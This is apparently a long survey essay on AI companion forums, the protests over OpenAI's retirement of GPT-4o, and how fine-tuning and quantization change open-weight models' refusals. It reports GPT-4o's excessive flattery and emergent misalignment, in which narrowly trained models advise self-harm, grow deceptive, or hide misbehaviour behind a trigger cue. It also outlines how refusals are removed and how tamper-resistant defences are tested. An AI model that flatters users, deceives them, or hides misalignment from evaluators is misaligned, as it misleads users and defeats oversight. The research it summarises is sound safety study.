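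The forum's rules require posts to be at least 95 per cent human-written, except in designated threads. They also ban arguments about whether AI is conscious, because the moderators found that these derailed all other discussion. The ban acts in a small way as a closure mechanism, since it lets members keep agreeing on the purpose of their companions while disagreeing about what they are.

A quarter of the posts described a clear overall benefit to the writer's life, and 3 per cent described harm. Some writers credited a companion with getting them through a crisis, but 9.5 per cent of posts acknowledged emotional dependence and 1.7 per cent mentioned suicidal thoughts. Popular posts on a supportive forum are a poor sample of how these relationships turn out. An AI model classified the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with a second model's. The study is more reliable on how members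 talk about their companions than on how the companions affect them.

Much of the discussion on companion forums is about things other than users' relationships with their bots. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) studied 5,504 posts from eight communities, most of them devoted to companion apps. Although Fabes had searched for phrases such as "I love" and "soulmate", only 45 per cent of the posts concerned the writer's own bot. Of those, 39 per cent were mainly about the relationship and another 21 per cent were about continuity, which covers lost memories, changes of personality and moves from one service to another. The continuity posts suggest that people put a lot of effort into keeping an AI companion the same. Fabes also cites a study by Chang and colleagues of more than 3,300 posts about romantic companions. Only 6 per cent of those posts were positive accounts of intimacy, and discussion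 shifted over the years towards technical faults and company rules.

Character.AI lets people create characters for others to talk to. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts by users, and found less interest in companionship than the service's reputation suggests. Many people used it for role-play that resembled romantic fiction, often with a domineering boyfriend or husband, or to write a long fantasy story with the model. Some complained that the characters turned sexual or violent when they did not want it, and many others that the characters were too tame. Users also disagreed about whether the company, the character's creator or the user was to blame for an unwelcome reply.

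The service built around characters is used largely for fiction, while a general-purpose assistant has become the most common partner on the best-studied forum for AI relationships. The studies cover different people and use different methods, so this difference may be smaller than it looks. Still, the contrast would have been hard to predict from how the companies described their products.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

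Many of the companions on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI depended on models that OpenAI could change or withdraw. The best-documented dispute over such a change concerns GPT-4o. The dates below come from OpenAI's (2026) announcement explaining the model's retirement and from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which compiles a chronology from the company's records.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
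| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, which stays ChatGPT's default model for 451 days |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reverses an update that made the model too flattering |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and most users lose access to GPT-4o |
| Later in August 2025 | OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying subscribers |
| 27 September 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that emotional conversations may switch to another model |
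| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT |

At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy as a demonstration. Within hours, users were posting petitions and protests under #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, dated 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks, with some overlap. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

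People also resented having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai found that 28 per cent of the posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights and consent, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The data did not show that they were more likely than other posts to use the language of grief. In the 31 posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced", 52 per cent used the language of rights. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since complaining about losing a choice is close to talking about rights. But it suggests that OpenAI would have faced objections even if nobody had grown attached to the model.

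The company gave way within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers got the model back. OpenAI later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

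OpenAI had reservations about that warmth, and had counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff, posting under a pseudonym, wrote that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". AI researchers call a model "aligned" when its behaviour matches what people intend or what is good for them. As with the high wheel of the penny-farthing, one group valued the model mainly for a feature that another considered hazardous.

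*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described the newer models as "cold," "robotic" and "soulless", and treats the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the model could do. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment a safety problem. OpenAI can't dismiss that worry, given how flattering GPT-4o had already proved. But the argument is hard to answer, because any protest against removing the model becomes another reason to remove it. It is also unfair to users who complained about lost work or the lack of notice.

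The restoration did not give everyone back the model they remembered. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI found it much stricter than before: "It pretty much won't go any further than a kiss." Another, ten months into what they considered a marriage, wrote after a first rejection, "They changed what we love". Users see only the replies, so they can't tell whether OpenAI has changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter, or has passed the conversation to another model. The company announced in September that it was sometimes passing conversations to another model, which gave users good reason to wonder. Of the posts in which Wu found a specific demand, 21 per cent objected to changes of this kind.

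When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good, it gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If OpenAI counted everyone who uses ChatGPT, the total included people on free plans, who could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among those who could must have been higher.

OpenAI also said that it had used the feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. In Pinch and Bijker's terms, this was an attempt at closure by redefining the problem. Protesters wanted a particular model, and OpenAI offered them qualities that any model could have. This may have fully satisfied someone who liked a cheerful tone, but it did not address the objection of someone who believed that Rui existed only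 in GPT-4o. OpenAI soon retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, on 11 March 2026, according to the help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's programming interface to people with some technical skill or a suitable app. But Wu reports that on 17 February the company removed the version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still on offer dates from November 2024, so it lacks any changes OpenAI made in the following year. Organisations have an easier time adapting to new releases because they can temporarily switch on selected older models, according to OpenAI's page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

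### What the protesters wanted, and where they went

The campaign continued for months after the first removal. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts under the same hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement. In the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, the most common reason was trust or an existing relationship (37 per cent), followed by GPT-4o's conversational style (31 per cent), users' rights (29 per cent) and the lack of an equal alternative (28 per cent).

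Wu also found that users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46 per cent of the posts that made a demand, and wanted access to the model in 42 per cent. They asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1 per cent. In about 3.5 per cent, they wanted some way to preserve the model or use it independently, and some of these users asked OpenAI to release the weights. Releasing them would have put users in a position more like the farmers', free to keep the model they had.

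The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to classify the posts, and has so far checked only the classification of reasons against other models and a human reader. The average account also posted about ten times, so committed campaigners count for more than people who complained once.

It is much harder to say how many people took their companions elsewhere. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, and Lai also found few accounts of people moving them. Lai explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit*, when dissatisfied customers leave, and *voice*, when they stay and complain. People who thought their companion existed only inside GPT-4o could not take it with them, so they could only complain.

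That explanation is plausible, but the samples would have produced much the same result even if it were false, because people who had happily settled on another service had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag about saving GPT-4o. Surveys of former users would be better evidence, but none of these studies includes one.

A companion can survive a move to another service or model if its user thinks of it as portable. Lai describes research by Jaime Banks on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users tried to recreate their companions on other services, while others mourned them as dead. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, some people carried a companion from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with saved conversations, written instructions and daily rituals. One of them advised others to treat retelling their history with the companion as a way of growing closer. Others tried to move their companions and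 felt they were talking to a stranger. One applied to work a 13-hour shift to earn the money to get the old model back.

There is even less evidence about companion users who switched to open-weight models. Hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA gave unannounced changes to hosted models as a reason for running their own, but the member who complained about such a change had lost work rather than a companion. Switching to an open-weight model would protect a new companion from updates, but it could not have brought GPT-4o back. A user could give the new model the old conversations and instructions, but different weights would produce the replies.

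### Closure by update

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for most of its users in a day, whereas manufacturers who wanted farmers to stop ploughing with their cars had to sell them tractors and wait decades. A hosted model's developer can combine several of the responses that carmakers used and make replacement compulsory. It can also watch how people react and adjust the product again the following week. This is closure through domination, in Prell's sense, and a developer can attempt it as often as it likes.

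An update to a hosted model meant for one group of users reaches all the others. Jailbreakers can treat a new safeguard as another challenge, but the same update may change a companion's personality that a user spent months establishing. A developer may have excellent reasons to make its model harder to manipulate or more careful in emotional conversations, and still change behavior that users had regarded as settled.

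Companion users had faced a similar change in February 2023, when Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Fabes recounts that users described losing a partner and that moderators of the Replika forum posted advice on suicide prevention. The company's chief executive later conceded that after the update a user's Replika had changed and "its personality was gone". Within weeks of the update, the company began to restore erotic role-play.

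Both companies retreated, at least for a time, when enough users objected. People who download a model neither have nor need this kind of influence. The influence was also uneven, since OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers and retired it six months later despite the largest wave of protest in Wu's data.

A company could withdraw a model with less damage. Software engineers face a similar problem when they remove a feature that other programs rely on. Wu cites research recommending that they first mark the feature as obsolete, tell people about the alternatives, and remove it only later. OpenAI skipped these steps for most users when it first removed GPT-4o, and gave two weeks' notice the second time. Lai suggests that companies also offer archives, optional access to older models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

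None of these measures settles how long a company should keep offering a model it considers bad for some of its users. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why a developer might want to keep control of a model. The update made GPT-4o flatter people too readily, and OpenAI could undo the mistake for everyone at once. If people had downloaded that version, some would probably still be using it, and a few might now be in romantic relationships with it.

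## What derivatives keep, and what they lose by accident

People who retrain a downloaded model don't fully control the result. The new version keeps traits of the original, including some they may not know about, and training it for one job can change how it behaves in others.

### What passes from parent to child

Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, traced the ability to work with images as well as text through the family trees of models on Hugging Face. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common in it, even if those traits were rare elsewhere. Cebrian used Laufer and colleagues' dataset of about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded parent-child links.

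Fine-tuners almost never added the ability to work with pictures. Of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generating models, only 50 (0.2 per cent) had a label for it. Of the 1,063 fine-tunes that had such a label, 1,005 (94.5 per cent) had a parent with one too. Three parents accounted for nearly half of the fine-tuning links between picture-handling models, although the table behind that figure includes more links than the text reports.

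Even 50 may be too many. Cebrian also found that 14 of 10,487 quantized copies of text models were labelled as able to process images. Quantizing a model cannot add that ability, so somebody probably mislabelled either the parent or the copy, and some of the 50 may be labelling mistakes too.

Adding sight to a language model takes an extra component to process images and a large collection of pictures with text to train it on, so most people start from a model that already handles both images and text. Image processing resembles the car engine in Varshney and colleagues' comparison, which users left alone because it was hard to modify. Cebrian did not track biases, opinions or refusals, which are much easier to change. About 60 per cent of the models that handle images also had no recorded parent, and some of those may have descended from text models.

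Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, come closer to measuring inherited behaviour. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families on ordinary conversations, using four lightweight methods, and tested 235 of the resulting models for harmful answers and social bias. The same harmless training had quite different effects depending on the parent model. Llama stayed comparatively stable and Qwen improved a little, while Gemma's safety fell the most and Mistral's results varied the most. Meta had given Llama two rounds of safety training, whereas Mistral had released its model without any, but four families are too few to prove that this caused the difference.

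Gains in safety did not reliably bring gains in fairness, and specialist training may not remove bias either. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version trained on medical texts and found that the medical version treated demographic groups less evenly than its parent did. The study suggests that clinical writing may concentrate such biases. It compared only one pair of models, so other medical versions may behave differently.

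### The model that started refusing again

Perplexity, an American AI search company, set out to remove a political slant from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model that avoided subjects sensitive for the Chinese government. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), some of this censorship came from filters in DeepSeek's own app that interrupted or overwrote answers, and people who downloaded the model did not get those filters. The rest of the censorship was in the weights they downloaded.

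Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 and published the result as R1 1776. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity's *R1 1776* page says that human annotators and AI judges checked the model on more than 1,000 examples, and that it reasoned as well as the original. The page also calls the model's information "unbiased", which is harder to verify than whether the model answers questions about Taiwan, because Perplexity has not disclosed exactly where the replacement answers came from.

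An independent test found that the refusals could return. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. They got the model to name sensitive subjects, used each one to find more, and then made ordinary requests about every subject to see which ones it refused. The full-precision model answered requests about politically sensitive subjects, but an 8-bit quantized copy refused ten groups of subjects that the full-precision model did not. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model described the protests, while the quantized copy said it could not answer.

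Perplexity's own paid service had been running the quantized copy, although the company had evaluated the full version during development. The problem had been fixed by 8 April 2025.

The smaller R1 1776 is descended from Meta's Llama 3.3, which answered questions on the same Chinese political subjects in Rager and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek trained a copy of Llama to reason like R1, and that copy refused to answer them. Perplexity's retraining suppressed the refusals, but compression brought them back.

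Rager and colleagues did not establish why, but rounding may explain it. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in DeepSeek's version and Perplexity's retraining moves it to 0.503. If the quantized file can store only multiples of 0.01, both become 0.50 and the change disappears. Retraining that makes many small adjustments could lose much of its effect this way, while the larger differences DeepSeek introduced survive. Since quantized copies are the most popular kind of derivative, many people may be running versions that nobody has tested.

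### Losing refusals by accident

Makers of uncensored models try to remove refusals, but other people weaken them by accident when they fine-tune a model. Qi and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 for one pass through widely used collections of harmless instructions with good answers. They then gave the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5, counting only scores of 5 as harmful. Training on a collection called Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and training on another, Dolly, raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent.

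OpenAI hosts GPT-3.5 Turbo and keeps its weights private, but this did not prevent the loss of safeguards, because customers could fine-tune the model through OpenAI's programming interface. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the same work, describes a hypothetical company that adapts a model for schoolchildren without realising that it has also weakened the safeguards. The brief recommends that providers warn customers about this risk.

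Fine-tuning a model on recipes and summaries can teach it to help with crimes. The training makes answers like those in the examples more likely, and these nearly always do what the user asks. Nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse. *DataShield* (2026) supports this account, finding that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but have become more compliant overall. The account also fits Jain and colleagues' picture of post-training as a thin wrapper over a model's capabilities.

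In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning weakens safeguards because of the training process or the content of the examples. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It became far less harmful than copies trained on the original answers to the same questions, so new content seems to cause most of the loss of safety. The similarity between the new data and the old may matter too. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safeguards lasted longer when the developer's safety data was less similar to the new training data.

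Later measurements of safety range from a severe loss to an improvement. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. It scored almost as well as before on medical questions but began to answer requests such as how to make illegal drugs. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two medical versions of another Llama model and found a dramatic loss in one and a small loss in the other. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, including school mathematics. The table gives each study's own measure of unsafe behaviour, so figures can be compared within a row but not between studies.

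| Study | Model and new training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, general instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| *SafeTune* | Llama 3.2 3B, medical consultations | 13.0% | 42.5% |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | Llama 3.1 8B, the UltraMedical version | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 27.0% | 8.5% |

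Some of this variation comes from the tests. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, its rate of harmful answers appeared to rise from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent. But the model had learned to reply to almost everything with a single letter, and the AI judge often marked those letters as unsafe, even though they gave no harmful information. The choice of test questions could also reverse the result. After mathematics training, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another.

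Chance also affects how many harmful requests a model fulfils. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same training with different random starting points, the share ranged from 73 to 82 per cent in the most extreme case. Researchers who train only one copy could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of their method.

The medical studies disagree about UltraMedical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found it consistently safer than its parent, while three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe. The two studies may have used different versions of UltraMedical, and one tested control of a hospital robot while the other tested medical questions.

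Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited models that other people had published on Hugging Face, whereas the researchers above chose what to train or test for their own purposes. Eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored on average 4.9 points worse on safety than Meta's instruction-following version. One of the eight was Meta's own base model, which had not been through the instruction-following version's post-training. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Four relatives of a small Qwen model showed no loss of safety on average.

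These losses are much smaller than those Qi and colleagues found, but the audit covered few models, including some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. One of those, a Llama copy with its refusals removed, lost only 1.9 points, so either the removal had worked badly or the tests missed much of its effect. Harmless fine-tuning can clearly weaken refusals, but nobody can yet predict by how much for a particular model.

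People who modify models can reduce the damage if they look for it. When Qi and colleagues mixed a few hundred examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8 to about 20 per cent, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. Repairs after training can work better, but they can also go wrong. *SafeTune* describes one that adds a safety adjustment to the weights, using the same arithmetic as model merging. A small adjustment raised the clinical assistant's refusal rate from 57.5 to 72.0 per cent. In a separate run at full strength, the rate fell to 13.5 per cent and the model lost much of its medical knowledge.

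### When narrow training spreads

Weakened refusals make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, but other training can make it give harmful advice in response to harmless questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity. This is called *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow, flawed task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

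Betley and colleagues had an AI judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Most later studies have used the same method, often with the same eight questions. The effect can be large in open-weight models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

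Domingues and colleagues ran a much broader test, training eight open-weight models on each of thirteen flawed datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration the model had used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

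If a model deceived people in 20 per cent of its answers before training and 60 per cent after, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always misbehaves.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and about 0.2 for four other models. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the flawed answers caused the shift. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect confused answers rather than malicious ones, since its scores on ordinary ability tests fell by 6.7 points.

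The two newest models changed least, with shifts of 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. That is encouraging, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the adapters could reach only part of it. Gemma 4 still became much more deceptive, with a shift of 0.425 on the deception measure. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

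Insecure code, the training material in the original experiment, had surprisingly little effect on these models. Averaged over all eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but it made the models more discriminatory. A company that used only those questions would have missed this change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which training on subtly harmful medical advice made two models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, but a single overall score would have hidden the change.

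Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think flawed training strengthens a villainous character, or "persona", that the model already knows how to play. Others think the model picks up on the intentions the data imply, or that the explanation lies in the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) strongly supports the persona account. The paper identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with the bad behaviour. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had received no flawed training made that model misbehave too.

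If that account is right, the modifier's data bring out something the developer's training had already put in the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further evidence that the parent model matters. They could use a model's internal activity before the flawed training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

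Blocking the pattern looks like a promising way to prevent emergent misalignment, but someone modifying a model has to suspect a problem before using this method. Domingues and colleagues write that other preventive methods have reduced emergent misalignment without eliminating it. Some have only hidden it, so the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains a particular cue.

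### What interpretation cannot explain

Pinch and Bijker's theory explains why Perplexity retrained R1. DeepSeek and Perplexity saw different problems in the same model, and each changed the weights to suit its own view. The theory does not explain why the quantized copy went back to refusing, since that happened without any group changing its view. Perplexity still regarded the model as uncensored, and DeepSeek had no further part in it.

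Accidental loss is also hard for the theory to explain because, under the theory, a loss is a problem only if some group notices it. A clinic that trains a model on consultations may notice only that the assistant has improved, because its staff never ask how to make illegal drugs. The farmers who ran saws from their cars also risked damage they did not intend, but a driver notices a broken gear, while a weakened refusal may go unnoticed until someone makes a harmful request.

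A defender of the theory could reply that safety researchers are a relevant social group too, and that the loss became a problem when they began to measure it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results partly support this reply, since the verdict on the same model varied with the test and the judge. People have to decide what counts as unsafe before they can measure it, but that decision doesn't change how the weights respond to training. The clinical assistant in *SafeTune* gave answers that its parent model had refused to give, and it would have done so whatever anyone thought of those answers.

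The theory therefore needs to be paired with an account of what happens when people change a model's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes R1's censorship as neither cleanly removable nor permanent, and the same may be true of most intended behaviour. Even a harmless fine-tune can remove a developer's refusals, and people who modify a model may also change behaviour they meant to keep. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that evaluating a base model says little about its derivatives. That goes too far, because the choice of parent model mattered considerably in Taraghi and colleagues' experiments, but it is a good reason to test the exact version that people will use, after any compression.

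This also makes closure harder. Even if the developer, the modifier and the users of an open-weight model all agreed on what it should refuse, the next round of fine-tuning might change its refusals without anyone having reconsidered that agreement.

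## Building models that resist modification

Developers who publish model weights have mostly relied on training models to refuse dangerous requests. But a model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons usually retains what it learned about them, so anyone who removes the refusals can get that information. Some researchers now want to build models that never learned the dangerous material, which a user would then have to teach from scratch, or models that are hard to retrain. They favor these approaches because every copy would have the same limits no matter who ran it.

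Building a model that resists modification would achieve closure through the design of the artefact. Carmakers warned farmers, threatened dealers and eventually sold better machines, but none designed a wheel that could not be fitted with a belt.

### What a refusal leaves in place

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous ability remains behind a model's refusals. Their *safety gap* is the difference in "effective dangerous capability" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimated that capability by multiplying two numbers:

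effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

The knowledge questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test. Its questions are mostly harmless, but they cover subjects a weapon-maker would need to know. The dangerous requests were a separate set. A single test with real requests and expert answers would have been more direct, but the researchers knew of none, and publishing one could help an attacker.

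The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55 to 85 per cent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it typically raised compliance from under 5 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. Multiplying accuracy by 95 per cent compliance would give the smallest model a score of 0.52 and the largest 0.81. With their safeguards on, all but one of the models scored below 0.05.

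The gap therefore widens as models grow, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. A developer that tests only the version it publishes will see little sign of this.

The score is rough. A model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would still score about 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The score may also overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones that stand in for them. But the exact score doesn't affect the main finding that Meta's safety training had changed what the models would say and left their knowledge almost untouched.

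### Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from ever learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They filtered such text out of the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The filter first searched each document for terms linked to the unwanted material, which cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second check and removed every document the search had flagged, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training required.

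The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing biology, although harmless training of this kind can accidentally weaken refusals.

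The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. However, they tested only factual knowledge, in models much weaker than the leading ones of the time.

The amount of retraining is less impressive in absolute terms, at about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training material. The WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless. Nobody has measured how much harder it would be to assemble dangerous material, or how much of it an attacker would need.

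Removing whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, so a biography that mentions its subject's heart operation would lose only those few words. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered one on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth when they removed whole documents.

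Filtering was also more effective in larger models. That is encouraging because the safety gap grows with size too, but leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than the ones in this experiment. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must understand a subject to decline questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

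Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model, between ordinary training steps, to get worse at predicting it. To match an unfiltered model, the resulting 1-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much medical retraining as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduces performance on the text the model is supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved as models got larger.

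OpenAI had less success with its downloadable models. It cut the material from several biology datasets by about half and filtered out text on hazardous biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger model with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology. Half the material was probably enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove nearly all of it.

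Some developers of biological models, which work with genes or proteins instead of ordinary text, already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

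Even a thoroughly filtered model can answer questions from a scientific paper that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that *circuit breaking*, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, helped to prevent this. But none of their defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together, although someone who has already found the right papers needs the model less.

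Filtering training data also seems to work for specialist knowledge but not for behavior such as toxicity. Models trained without toxic text have not proved reliably harder to make toxic, perhaps because being offensive requires no specialist facts. Complying with a request doesn't require them either, so filtering does little to protect most of the refusals that makers of uncensored models remove.

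Filtering is harder still to apply to computer security. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) ask whether it can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. A model must be able to recognise a flaw in a program to help repair it. GLM-5.3's most worrying ability is of this kind, so filtering, the best-tested protection, may not suit the open-weight model that has caused most alarm.

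### Rehearsing the attack

A developer that filters badly may find out only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. Training for tamper resistance can begin with a finished model. Suppose θ₀ stands for that model's weights and θ for the weights the developer will publish. U(θ) is the model's performance on useful tasks and H(θ) its performance on harmful ones. An attack, a, changes the published weights from θ to a(θ). The developer wants both of these to hold:

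U(θ) ≥ U(θ₀) − ε

H(a(θ)) ≤ τ, for every attack a within a given budget

Under the first condition, protection may reduce the model's usefulness by no more than a small amount, ε. Under the second, harmful performance must stay below a ceiling, τ, even after someone tampers with the weights. Proud and Fram (2026) state the goal in much the same way in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They add that harmful performance must stay low however a tester asks the questions, and at the numerical precision people will actually use.

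No developer can try every attack, so researchers simulate some. In one common approach, they attack a copy of the model, see how much harmful ability returns, and adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less. Repeating this many times amounts to maximising

U(θ) − λ × (average of H(a(θ)) over the simulated attacks)

where λ sets how much usefulness the developer will trade for resistance. Say λ is 0.5 and a change to the weights costs 2 points of usefulness but lowers harmful performance after an attack by 30 points. The net gain is 0.5 × 30 − 2 = 13 points, so training would favour the change.

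Defences against modification are meant to resist every attack, but they are trained against only a sample. Researchers often report that their own defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other people test these defences, the best last for only several hundred steps of retraining. Defences that survive longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left the TAR method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that retraining could undo it and that it weakened the model's general abilities.

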